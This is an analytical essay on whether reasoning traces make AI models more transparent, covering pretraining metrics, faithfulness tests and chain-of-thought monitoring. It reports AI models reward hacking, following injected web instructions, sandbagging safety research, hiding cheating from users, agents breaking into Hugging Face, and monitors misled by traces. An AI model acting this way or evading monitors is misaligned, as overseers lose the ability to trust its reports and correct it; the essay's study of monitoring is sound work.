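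Epoch AI also notes that the number of tokens needed for a given score falls quickly. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low-effort setting needed about 5 million. The newer model costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI estimates that, across many tasks, the cost of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which compiled historical prices for running benchmarks, reports the same range. It also finds that much of the progress in the best performance has required more expensive models.

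Epoch AI's analysis was about cost, but its FrontierMath figures also matter for transparency. The newer model reached the same accuracy with one-eighth of the tokens, so it left much less text to read. Some of the missing text was probably repetition and dead ends, which a reader would not need, but some may have been steps that the newer model can do in its activations. Epoch AI notes that models are quickly getting better at reasoning within a single forward pass, and that this trend does not seem to come from reinforcement learning.

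Longer reasoning explains most of the original jump, but the length needed for any particular problem keeps shrinking. Frontier models still write long traces because people keep giving them harder problems.

### What pretraining contributed

All of these estimates start from benchmark scores, which mix the effects of pretraining with those of everything that came after. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a measurement of pretraining alone, in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who was arguing for common limits on AI development. The measurement is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token:

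log-perplexity = −average of ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. A token the model gave a 50% probability counts as 0.69, and one it gave 25% counts as 1.39. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that pretraining is designed to reduce. OpenAI measured it on its own code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, it used a fixed snapshot that it had held out of the training data.

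| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | about 45% or more |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column converts the error back into a probability by taking *e* to the power of minus the log-perplexity.

Most of the improvement on OpenAI's chart came after GPT-5.2. That model, from December 2025, differs little from GPT-4, from March 2023. The main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The line began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and then dropped steeply through GPT-6.2 Astra to an unreleased model. OpenAI attributes the steep part mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a smaller extent to AI doing some of the research.

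GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4. If its pretraining was barely better, nearly all of the difference must have come from post-training (all the training after pretraining) and the long reasoning it made possible. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. OpenAI's measure of pretraining barely changed while capabilities sped up. The speedup began a few months before o1, so reasoning models can't fully explain it.

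Log-perplexity doesn't measure the contribution of reasoning, which OpenAI lists among the metric's drawbacks. Written reasoning raises a model's capabilities drastically without lowering its perplexity, because the test has the model predict each token of a fixed text immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. We would therefore expect the flat stretch on the chart if progress came through longer traces, but also if it came from post-training that improved the answers without making the model's output longer. The chart can't distinguish between these explanations, so the case for length still rests on analyses like Ord's.

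Pretraining may also have contributed more in those years than the flat line suggests. Raschka thinks the same chart confirms that pretraining never plateaued and only attracted less attention than reinforcement learning. He would like to see it redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would change how the chart reads, because a company that matches GPT-4's log-perplexity with a smaller, cheaper model has made progress that a chart by release date doesn't show. GPT-4.5 suggests that OpenAI could have reached a lower log-perplexity at the time by paying for a larger model.

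Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the results. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model's average error per token is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the passage equally well has an average error of 0.96 and looks worse. A real improvement of that size would not show up.

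The same effect distorts comparisons between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their error per token. A change of tokenizer around GPT-4o could have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4, but it could not explain the fall after GPT-5.2 if OpenAI kept the newer tokenizer. There is also little held-out code, so small differences between models are less reliable.

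Small differences can also matter more than they appear to. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value. If it were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable error.

The flat stretch probably reflects a real pattern from 2023 to 2025, at least at OpenAI. In those years, better post-training and longer reasoning produced most of the gains, and the early reasoning models got most of their advantage from reasoning for longer. This was no longer true in 2026, when pretraining was improving quickly again.

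It is harder to say how much pretraining and longer reasoning each contribute now. Pachocki credits lower log-perplexity for the sudden success on open mathematics problems, which began when OpenAI moved to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He also says GPT-4's pretraining made it good enough at written reasoning to be worth training further, so a better pretrained model may get more out of every token it writes. His essay doesn't report how long the mathematics model's reasoning traces were, or how well it did on the same problems without them.

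## The argument that gains from written reasoning are more transparent

The recent progress that came from longer reasoning traces, however large, made AI more transparent only if gains made that way are easier to inspect than the same gains made another way. Two years before the first reasoning models, researchers were already defending versions of the claim that such gains are easier to inspect, though they had a rather different kind of system in mind.

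### Steps that people understand

Stuhlmüller and Byun set out an early version of this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, the organization behind the AI research assistant Elicit. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process-based to outcome-based. Process-based systems consist of steps that people understand and supervise directly. In outcome-based systems, an algorithm adjusts all the parts to improve the final result.

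One of their examples is whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each reports a randomized trial on similar people, discard those that don't, and summarize the rest. Developers could train each step on human demonstrations without knowing how the supplements affected anyone who took them.

This would help with tasks like long-range forecasting, where data on outcomes are hard or impossible to get. Ought's other reason was safety. If a powerful system can raise its score by corrupting the measurement, training on the score will eventually teach it to do so. A system built from steps that people understand has less opportunity to do this, because it contains less black-box computation and fewer intermediate results that nobody can read.

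Dividing a system into parts isn't enough to make it transparent. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts what follows a move and one that evaluates the result. Its developers trained all three together to maximize reward, so the second network need not contain anything a person would recognize as a model of the game. Ought expected this kind of training to remain appealing because training a whole system on a single metric almost always improves that metric, even though the parts then lose their separate meanings.

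Tamera Lanham applied a similar idea to reasoning traces in *Externalized reasoning oversight* in August 2022. She proposed making a language model think out loud and using the text to oversee it. This would require tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and tools that scan the reasoning for deception or power-seeking, for example. Overseers could then reject the way a model reached a conclusion even when the conclusion looked fine. To make a model depend more on its text, she suggested giving it fewer layers, or training it against a second network trained to predict the final answer from the model's activations halfway through.

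The approach was attractive partly because developers already used step-by-step prompting to raise accuracy, so the safety benefit would come with a technique they wanted anyway. But Lanham left open whether to train the reasoning end to end, a practice Ought wanted to avoid. A commenter on her post warned that training a model on correct conclusions would encourage it to pack more information into each word than people do.

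Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argued that, at a fixed level of capability, it is safer to rely more on language-model agents and less on larger models. He was defending the publication of findings about such agents by ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. An agent such as AutoGPT calls a language model many times, and each call handles a step that a person could understand. Christiano argued that the model's guess about what a person would do enters at every step, and that people can more easily see what the whole system is doing and intervene. An agent can also reach a given level of capability with a less powerful model, which he thought made the model less likely to learn to deceive its trainers.

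Christiano made nearly the modern claim of differential transparency, but he applied it to agents that people assemble from understandable parts. In the discussion of his post, a critic predicted that developers would get better agents by training them end to end in complicated environments, and that traces would become less faithful. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference, and he offered to bet that the gap between a model's snap judgments and its written reasoning would widen. Each was partly right. The gap widened with o1 a year later, but long traces became useful only through reinforcement learning on outcomes.

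### The need to think out loud, and the habit

By July 2025, when Korbak and colleagues published their position paper, developers were training reasoning models on final answers, and nobody designed or checked the individual steps. The argument could no longer depend on how people had built the system, so the paper bases it on two claims about how the models behave.

Korbak and colleagues argue that models need to think out loud on hard enough tasks, because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes something down. They add that people can, by default, understand what the model writes, and they call the combination the externalized reasoning property.

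Their argument from this property to safety also requires the worst harms to be hard tasks. They think this is likely for harms that require planning and avoiding detection, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to another computer. But they call it an open question because some dangerous actions will take little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI with high-stakes work. As models get better at reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will be hard enough for the property to apply.

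The second claim is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading malicious instructions on a web page. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models often fail to keep information out of their traces even when told to. Still, a habit is a weaker basis for transparency than a need, since a model might drop it after learning that someone reads its traces, or because training penalized long ones.

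Korbak also described the outcome as lucky. He said that ten years earlier, researchers expected agents to be neural networks that reasoned in high-dimensional vector spaces, and that overseers could have judged such agents only by their behavior.

### Five premises and what would refute them

Put together, the modern argument needs all of the following:

1. The gain depends on the trace. This would be false if a model kept its higher score when it had to answer at once, or when someone replaced its reasoning with filler of the same length.
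2. The trace is legible. This would be false if competent readers couldn't follow it, or if a paraphrase with the same plain meaning left the model much less able to reach the answer.
3. The trace reflects the computation that matters. This would be false if models often did harmful things while their traces contained only innocent reasoning.
4. Training leaves these properties intact. This would be false if one model did steadily worse on the same tests at later points in its training.
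5. The realistic alternative is a more opaque route to the same capability. This would be false if developers would otherwise have taken a more readable route or not reached the capability at all, or if people could read activations as well as text.

Researchers can test the first three on a finished model. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) offers metrics that take little compute for three ways they can fail. A model may invent a justification for an answer it has already chosen, hide information in text that reads normally, or write meaningless filler while it computes internally. To check the metrics, the researchers trained models to fail in these ways.

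If a model's accuracy falls when its reasoning trace is removed, this shows only that the model needs the extra tokens. Testing whether it also needs their content requires replacing the words with filler. In the filler experiment by Pfau and colleagues, removing the dots would have greatly reduced the model's accuracy, although the dots contained no information.

One critic of Lanham's proposal argued that an AI could cause enormous harm as a side effect of some large project without ever thinking about the harm, much as people wipe out species by clearing forests. Even the most faithful trace would then contain nothing to flag, and the overseer would have to work out the consequences alone. Lanham accepted this limit and said she was targeting only reasoning that people would disapprove of. A trace can still help a reader work out the consequences of a plan.

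Testing the effects of training requires access to versions of the same model from several stages of training, which usually only its developer has. OpenAI had to investigate these effects after it accidentally graded some models' reasoning traces during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying those models.

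### Compared with what?

Testing a single model cannot show what developers would have done without long traces. Much of the disagreement about reasoning models comes from people comparing them with different things.

In *o1 is a bad idea*, Demski (2024) compared o1 with an ordinary model prompted to reason step by step. He argued that when GPT-4 writes out its steps, they are, in a weak sense, how it reaches the answer, because nobody trained it to prompt itself cleverly. o1's training rewards any pattern that leads to better answers. This can improve the reasoning expressed in the text, but it can also promote subtle ways for the model to cue itself and, in principle, a private language. By this comparison, reasoning models made AI less transparent.

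One reply to Demski was that it depends on the alternative, and it ranked four kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models with light further training, used inside programs that people design | Highest | Lowest |
| Models trained to write long traces, with measures to keep the traces faithful | Second | Third |
| The same without those measures, so that traces drift into a private jargon | Third | Second |
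| Models that pass their reasoning forward in activations instead of text | Lowest | Highest |

The ranks are one person's prediction from late 2024. But they show how Demski and Korbak could both be right, because reasoning models look worse than the first row but better than the last.

The approach in the first row was hardly a realistic way to reach the same capability, at least in competition mathematics, where GPT-4o scored far below o1 even with a vote among 64 attempts. A cleverly designed program around GPT-4o might have done better than a vote, but it would have had to close a large gap. A larger network was a more plausible substitute on some tasks. The extra pretraining that Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 on hard science questions was expensive but feasible. On problems that need very long chains of dependent steps, a larger network might not have been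 enough either, and the realistic alternative was to go without the capability for a while.

For the first reasoning models, the comparison probably favors written reasoning, because the other routes to the same scores were less readable or didn't exist yet. This advantage applies to reading text and may not extend to other methods of inspection. Kidd (2025), in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, pointed out that a smaller model with a long trace could have about as many internal concepts as a larger model, packed more densely and therefore harder to extract. He thought the effect on activation research was unclear. The Frontier Model Forum judged in January 2026 that methods for reading activations could not yet replace the trace.

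Christiano's comparison holds capability fixed, but developers don't. Suppose a small model with a long trace matches a much larger one with no trace. A reader would learn more from the smaller model. But once the method works, a developer can also train the larger model to write long traces. The result is more capable than either original model, and it does as much hidden computation per token as the large one did. It may still be easier to inspect than any other system of the same ability, but harder to oversee than anything people had a year earlier. This is close to what happened in 2026, with pretraining improving quickly again.

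### If it makes dangerous AI arrive sooner

Gains from readable reasoning can still lead to dangerous capability, and may do so faster. In 2023 Christiano put rough numbers on this concern. Developers were spending billions on larger models and, he supposed, only millions on agents. If agents turned out to matter, a small later investment would cause a sudden jump in capability, which he called an overhang. Working on agents earlier would use up some of the easy improvements and slow later progress.

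His reasoning fits in one line:

net benefit = *r* × *v* − 1

Here *r* is the number of days of delay gained later for each day that AI progress speeds up now, and *v* is the value of a later day relative to a day now. Christiano guessed that *r* was about 0.5. He put *v* at 2, or often much more, because people do more useful safety work and governments are more attentive when AI is already powerful. With *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, the net benefit is zero. With *v* = 4, it is worth one present day for each day of speeding up. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable for *r*, and at *r* = 0 the whole day is lost whatever the value of *v*.

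This leaves open whether the net effect is good or bad, as Christiano acknowledged. He tentatively guessed that better agents would be good on balance, setting aside any effect on evaluations. But he would strongly discourage anyone from trying to improve safety by speeding up their development, since other researchers were already seeking the same improvements.

The overhang argument also gives little reason to speed up reasoning models now, whatever its strength in 2023. Christiano noted that *r* must average zero across all kinds of progress and is naturally lower, even negative, where investment is already high. Written reasoning was neglected in 2023, but by 2025 it was a main focus of every large developer.

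A related defense is that someone would have found the technique anyway. Christiano reported that several people discovered chain-of-thought prompting independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained GPT-3. This is good evidence for the defense as applied to prompting, but weaker evidence for large-scale reinforcement learning on traces, which took money and many engineering decisions. Still, DeepSeek's release four months after o1 suggests that the method wasn't hard to reproduce. If reasoning models were bound to appear, their inventors deserve little blame for speeding up AI progress, but also little credit for making AI more readable.

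Kidd thought the cost of running such models might limit the danger. OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting, so nobody could cheaply run a vast number of copies of a model like it as soon as its training ended. But he also noted that these costs were falling about tenfold a year. Gwern, a writer on AI, replied that a developer could use such a model without selling access to it, by training the next model on its successful traces so that the next one finds the answers with less searching. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, raises the same possibility and warns that it could shorten the time to transformative AI while policymakers know less about the best models. In that case, outsiders might never see the written reasoning that speeds up progress.

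### Trained on outcomes after all

The methods that produced reasoning models are close to what the 2022 authors hoped to avoid. Under Ought's definitions, rewarding correct final answers is outcome-based training, even if the trace looks like a process. The trace is more like MuZero's middle network, because one would expect it to be meaningful but the reward doesn't require it to be.

Some people working on safety noticed this sooner than others. In December 2024, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* expressed disappointment that developers had turned to reinforcement learning for capability instead of staying with pure language modeling, as its author had hoped. Kidd first expected reinforcement learning on traces to amount to process supervision and counted it as weakly good news. He later withdrew the claim in a note added to his post, and said that more of this training would make him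 more worried.

The best reply replaces the older safety case with a new one. Korbak and colleagues compare the trace to activations, since training shapes both only through their contribution to a good answer. On this view, the trace is informative because it is not supervised. Early evidence was consistent with this view. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and other reasoning models more faithful?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the hint changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a model without reasoning training.

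This reverses Ought's advice from 2022, which was that people should supervise each step so that they could trust it. Korbak and colleagues worry that supervising the steps would teach models to write what the supervisor likes, though they grant that some forms of supervision might make models reason more safely. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ought's steps were separate tasks done by different components, and a person could check the result of each one. A trace is a single model's working memory, and rewarding the model for how the trace reads doesn't necessarily change what the model computes.

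The objection succeeds against anyone who treats reasoning models as the process-based systems of the earlier literature, because nobody built reasoning models so that each step has a known role. Their traces are readable because the models learned human language in pretraining and reinforcement learning has not yet changed how they use it too much. Developers have to keep checking that this is still true.

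### False confidence

People who can read a model's trace may also think they understand the model when they don't. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) says traces look like a convincing paper trail of a model's thoughts, and quotes the complaint that much of the text isn't useful and could be removed. For *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire trained probes, small programs that try to predict a model's final answer from its activations, and applied them before the model had finished reasoning. The probes showed that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had often settled on an answer while they still appeared to be deliberating in the text, especially early in the traces for easier questions.

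Korbak thinks such findings exaggerate the problem, because researchers mostly test models on tasks that don't require a reasoning trace. Goodfire's results partly support him, since performative reasoning was most common on easier tasks and moments like "Wait" tended to occur when the model was really uncertain. But a reader usually doesn't know whether a given model needs a trace for a given problem, and which problems need one changes with each new model.

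The danger is greatest when a monitor finds nothing. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks, and a monitor reading its traces flags 80% of the cheating and 1% of the honest work. A flagged task then has about a 90% chance of involving cheating, and an unflagged one about a 2% chance. Now suppose a later model cheats just as often but does more of its planning in its activations, and the monitor catches only 20% of the cheating while still flagging 1% of the honest work. A flag is still a fairly good sign of cheating, at about 69%, but an unflagged task now has about an 8% chance of involving cheating, close to the 10% we would assume without a monitor. The monitor would flag fewer tasks than before, and a developer who still trusted the old catch rate would think the model had become safer.

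Korbak and colleagues write that when a model doesn't need to think out loud, monitoring its reasoning can catch some misbehavior but is not by itself strong evidence of safety.

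## How much a trace reveals about what the model did

A monitor that reads a trace can only use what the model wrote down, so it matters how much models leave out. Researchers mainly test this by planting a clue in a question and checking whether the trace mentions it, or by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. The two methods sometimes give different results for the same trace, because the first measures whether the trace reports what influenced the answer, and the second measures whether the answer depends on the trace.

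### Planting a clue

In a hint test, researchers give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a clue that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer when the clue is there, the clue probably influenced it. The researchers then read the trace to see whether it mentions the clue:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose trace mentions the clue / all answers that the clue changed

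Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, ordinary chat models that reasoned step by step only when prompted. One of their clues was that the right answer to every worked example before the question was (A). The clues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36% on 13 tasks. The traces contained plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the clues.

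In 2025, Anthropic researchers repeated the test on two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, recounts the results. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

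The percentages depend a lot on the setup. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% here but 59% in Chua and Evans's test with the Stanford professor. Models also change their answers at random from one run to the next, which can distort the disclosure rate. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions but would have switched on 10 of them anyway, and it mentions the hint in 10 of the other 20. The measured disclosure rate is 33%, but the model mentioned the hint in half of the cases where the hint changed its answer. Copying a hinted answer also takes no reasoning, so most hint tests cover cases in which the model could answer without its trace.

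Both of Anthropic's test models date from early 2025. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the company still reports unfaithful reasoning in its 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, though less of it in more powerful models. Size alone may not explain the improvement. Xin cites a study of twelve open reasoning models in which training method and model family predicted disclosure better than the number of weights did.

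A low disclosure rate shows that models leave out things that influenced them, but not that the steps they wrote are false. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava (2026) made this point in reply to the hint tests, in a paper published at the ACL conference in July. They showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

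Suppose the answer to a question depends on how an ambiguous word is read, and a remark in the prompt favors answer D. The model might read the word in the sense that makes D correct, work through the problem on that basis and arrive at D without mentioning the remark. The written steps would have produced the answer, and changing one of them might well change it. But a reader wouldn't learn why the model chose that sense.

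Zaman and Srivastava make a good argument against the view that such traces are mostly invented. Their argument is less useful for a monitor that has to detect the hint itself. If the hint came from a malicious web page, a trace that doesn't mention it omits exactly what the monitor needed, however faithful the rest of the trace may be.

### Changing the trace

In 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed a way to oversee written reasoning and called for tests of whether that reasoning is authentic. She and her colleagues at Anthropic published several such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They changed a finished trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue, rewording it, or replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the part they changed.

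The answers changed much more often on some tasks than on others. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their traces. Lanham and colleagues compared model sizes using a simpler measure, how often a model gave the same answer with a trace as without one. A larger model can solve more questions without a trace, so it will more often reach the same answer either way.

This measure can make a weak model look as if it ignores its reasoning, because a model that picks (A) whenever it is unsure will give the same answer with and without a trace. Xin describes a replication by Bentham and colleagues (2024) in three model families. Much of the apparent unfaithfulness of small models disappeared once they corrected for such habits, and the corrected measure closely followed accuracy. They therefore questioned whether it measured faithfulness or simply ability.

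In Xin's four-box experiment, published in October 2026, larger models were more likely to carry a planted error forward, which showed that they rely more on their traces. Suppose the boxes hold B, A, D, C after step 3, and the next step swaps the contents of boxes 1 and 2. The correct result is A, B, D, C. If Xin changes the arrangement written at step 3 to A, B, C, D, a model that relies on the text will write B, A, C, D next. Each edit leads to exactly one such result, so a program can check whether the model followed the edit.

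| Models, after post-training | Weights (billions) | Edits the model followed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 | 18%, 85%, 91%, 94%, nearly 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12 | 27%, 85%, 98% |
| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8 | 7%, 29%, 73% |

For Qwen3, including the versions without post-training, Xin fitted an S-shaped curve:

share of edits followed ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(log₁₀ *N* − *b*)))

*N* is the number of weights in the model's layers, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and *b* sets its midpoint. The curve passes 50% at about 1.1 billion weights.

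Size matters mainly because larger models are better at the task. Across all 25 models, the share of edits a model followed had a correlation of 0.99 with how accurately it tracked the boxes without edits. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that can't apply a swap correctly can't carry an error forward correctly either. Xin therefore looked separately at problems where the model's own steps had been right up to the edit. On these, the smallest post-trained Qwen3 followed 44% of edits, up from 18% overall, and the largest still followed nearly all of them, so small models losing track doesn't fully explain the trend with size.

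Post-training made little difference. In Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion weights, the versions with and without it were within three percentage points of each other on the same problems. This is mildly reassuring, but Xin ran the models with long reasoning turned off, so we can infer little from it about how reinforcement learning affects long traces.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tasks differ in whether the models needed to write out steps. A large model could answer many of Lanham and colleagues' questions without a trace, so the written steps may be redundant for those questions. With four or more swaps, the models in Xin's study had to get their answers from the text they had written.

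Some edits are also easier to recover from than others. If someone changes "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 5" in the apple problem, a good model can redo the subtraction because the question still contains the 23 and the 20. Xin cites an experiment on 13 models in which larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones when researchers inserted errors into mathematical reasoning. To recover in the box problem, a model has to ignore the written arrangement and redo every swap from the start without writing anything down. A model could therefore be better than another at correcting local slips and also depend more on its written record.

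Whether reliance rises or falls with size seems to depend on how hard the task is for the model. The larger Qwen3 models could already solve some two-swap problems without a trace, and Xin expects reliance on such short traces to fall eventually, though the study didn't observe a fall. It also tested only one kind of task and only models of up to 14 billion weights, which are far smaller than the frontier models developers most want to monitor. For frontier models, Xin suggests watching how well they do when they must answer immediately.

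When a model's answer changes to match an edit to its trace, the answer depends on what the trace says, but the model may also be doing other computation in its activations. Rewording the trace tests for one version of this, in which the model hides information in its exact choice of words.

Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish results from hint tests, edits and paraphrases together, before and after post-training, because no single test catches every way a trace can mislead. They found no leading developer that reports the full set.

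### Reading traces after a break-in

All of these tests run under controlled conditions, where researchers can ask the same question twice. An incident in July 2026 showed how useful traces are when investigators have to reconstruct events afterwards. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' reasoning and behavior in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

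A record of network traffic could have shown which machines the agents reached, but much less about why they went there. Purpose is largely what distinguishes studying the scorer from stealing the answers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also investigated, wrote that the work would have been greatly hampered without the traces, as Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) reports.

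Investigators with this many traces are in a better position than the hint tests suggest. If each of 700 agents independently had only a 1% chance of writing down its real reason for joining, the chance that at least one wrote it down would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. Investigators can then check what they find against the agents' messages and actions.

The calculation fails if all the agents leave out the same thing. The patient's sex almost never appeared in the traces that Bürger and colleagues studied, so reading more of them would hardly have helped. OpenAI found a similar gap when GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks presented as safety research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to the OpenAI post quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

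The Hugging Face traces showed how the attack happened but did not stop it. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has said its trace-monitoring system would probably have caught the activity had it been running. That is plausible, but it is the company's judgment of its own system. To know how well such a monitor works, we need to run it on traces and check what it flags.

### A monitor that did worse with the trace

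The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported conflicting results on how much traces reveal. Monitors that saw only the actions of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, were significantly less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning, according to the news site Forkast. The model often omitted or played down its cheating strategies in the summaries it wrote for users, but called them cheating in its trace. In 76% of the cases where it continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it, so a monitor could detect the sabotage by reading the trace literally.

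The later result came from a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, read records where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace, Exame reports.

This is odd because the monitor had strictly more information. If it had ignored the trace, it would still have missed 19%. Something in the added text must have led it to clear records it would otherwise have flagged.

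Both figures count only missed violations, but a monitor that becomes more lenient usually raises fewer false alarms too. Guan and colleagues' monitorability score accounts for both by multiplying the share of violations caught by the share of harmless cases passed. With the trace, the monitor caught 49% of violations, so its score could be at most 0.49. Without the trace, it caught 81%, so its score was above 0.49 unless it flagged about 40% or more of the harmless cases. A monitor with that many false alarms would be close to useless, so the trace probably made this one worse overall.

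OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why, or give the number of records compared. The traces may have contained persuasive excuses. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved an action, and the monitor might then accept an action that would have looked suspicious on its own. Davies and Bearman warn that biased reasoning in a trace can mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to deceive it. In that case the trace could still be faithful, because the model really did use the bad argument to reach its decision.

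AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, in which case GPT-6.2 Astra would tend to accept arguments that GPT-6 Astra had accepted. The obvious test is to give the traces to another company's model, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

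We have only one comparison of unknown size, in a simulation, with one monitor. It refutes the assumption that a monitor always does better with the trace, but we can infer little from it about how often a trace makes a monitor do worse. Exame also mentions tests presented at the ICML conference in which reading the trace exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only actions. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an otherwise gloomy commentary, thezvi acknowledges that monitors that saw both traces and actions could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra.

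A developer can reduce the danger by monitoring the actions and the trace separately. If one monitor reads only the actions, another reads the trace, and the system raises an alarm when either does, it can't miss more violations than the action monitor would alone, though it will raise more false alarms. In *CoT Red-Handed* (2025), Arnav and colleagues tested a related design that scores the reasoning and the actions separately and averages the two scores, and it did better than either monitor alone. They too found that rationalizations in a trace could mislead the monitor, especially when the sabotage would have been fairly obvious from the actions.

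OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now all publish some comparison of monitoring with and without the trace. Davies and Bearman found that the tasks, conditions and measures differ too much for a comparison between the companies. They want developers to test monitors on the actions alone, the trace alone, and both together, and to include a scenario with biased reasoning.

Results from any such exercise may also not carry over to ordinary use. In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were in an evaluation. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures miss any suspicions that stayed in the activations and were not written down. Still, the difference would have been much harder for OpenAI to notice without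 the traces.

### Evidence or explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues object to calling a trace an explanation. A transformer does many computations in parallel across its layers, while a trace presents a single line of steps. The trace can therefore leave out influences that mattered, or describe reasoning the model didn't use, and still read like a complete account. They worry most about fields such as medicine and law, where people may act on the account. By their count, about a quarter of recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning treat it as a way to interpret models. They want researchers to confirm by experiment that the written steps caused the answer before anyone relies on them as an explanation.

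Defenders of monitoring can accept nearly all of this, since they want evidence of misbehavior and don't need a complete account. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its own strategy was cheating, that was important evidence, even if the model left other things unwritten. Investigators can also check specific claims in a trace. If an agent writes that it is looking for the scoring program, they can check the logs to see which files it opened. OpenAI's 2025 monitoring study, which found that traces helped catch cheating on programming tasks, relied on this kind of evidence.

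The dispute matters more in tasks like the diagnosis task of Bürger and colleagues. A doctor who wants to know whether the patient's sex affected the answer needs an explanation of that answer, and the trace almost never included one. Here Barez and colleagues are right, and the trace could do harm by giving the doctor a full and sensible medical argument that omits the relevant fact.

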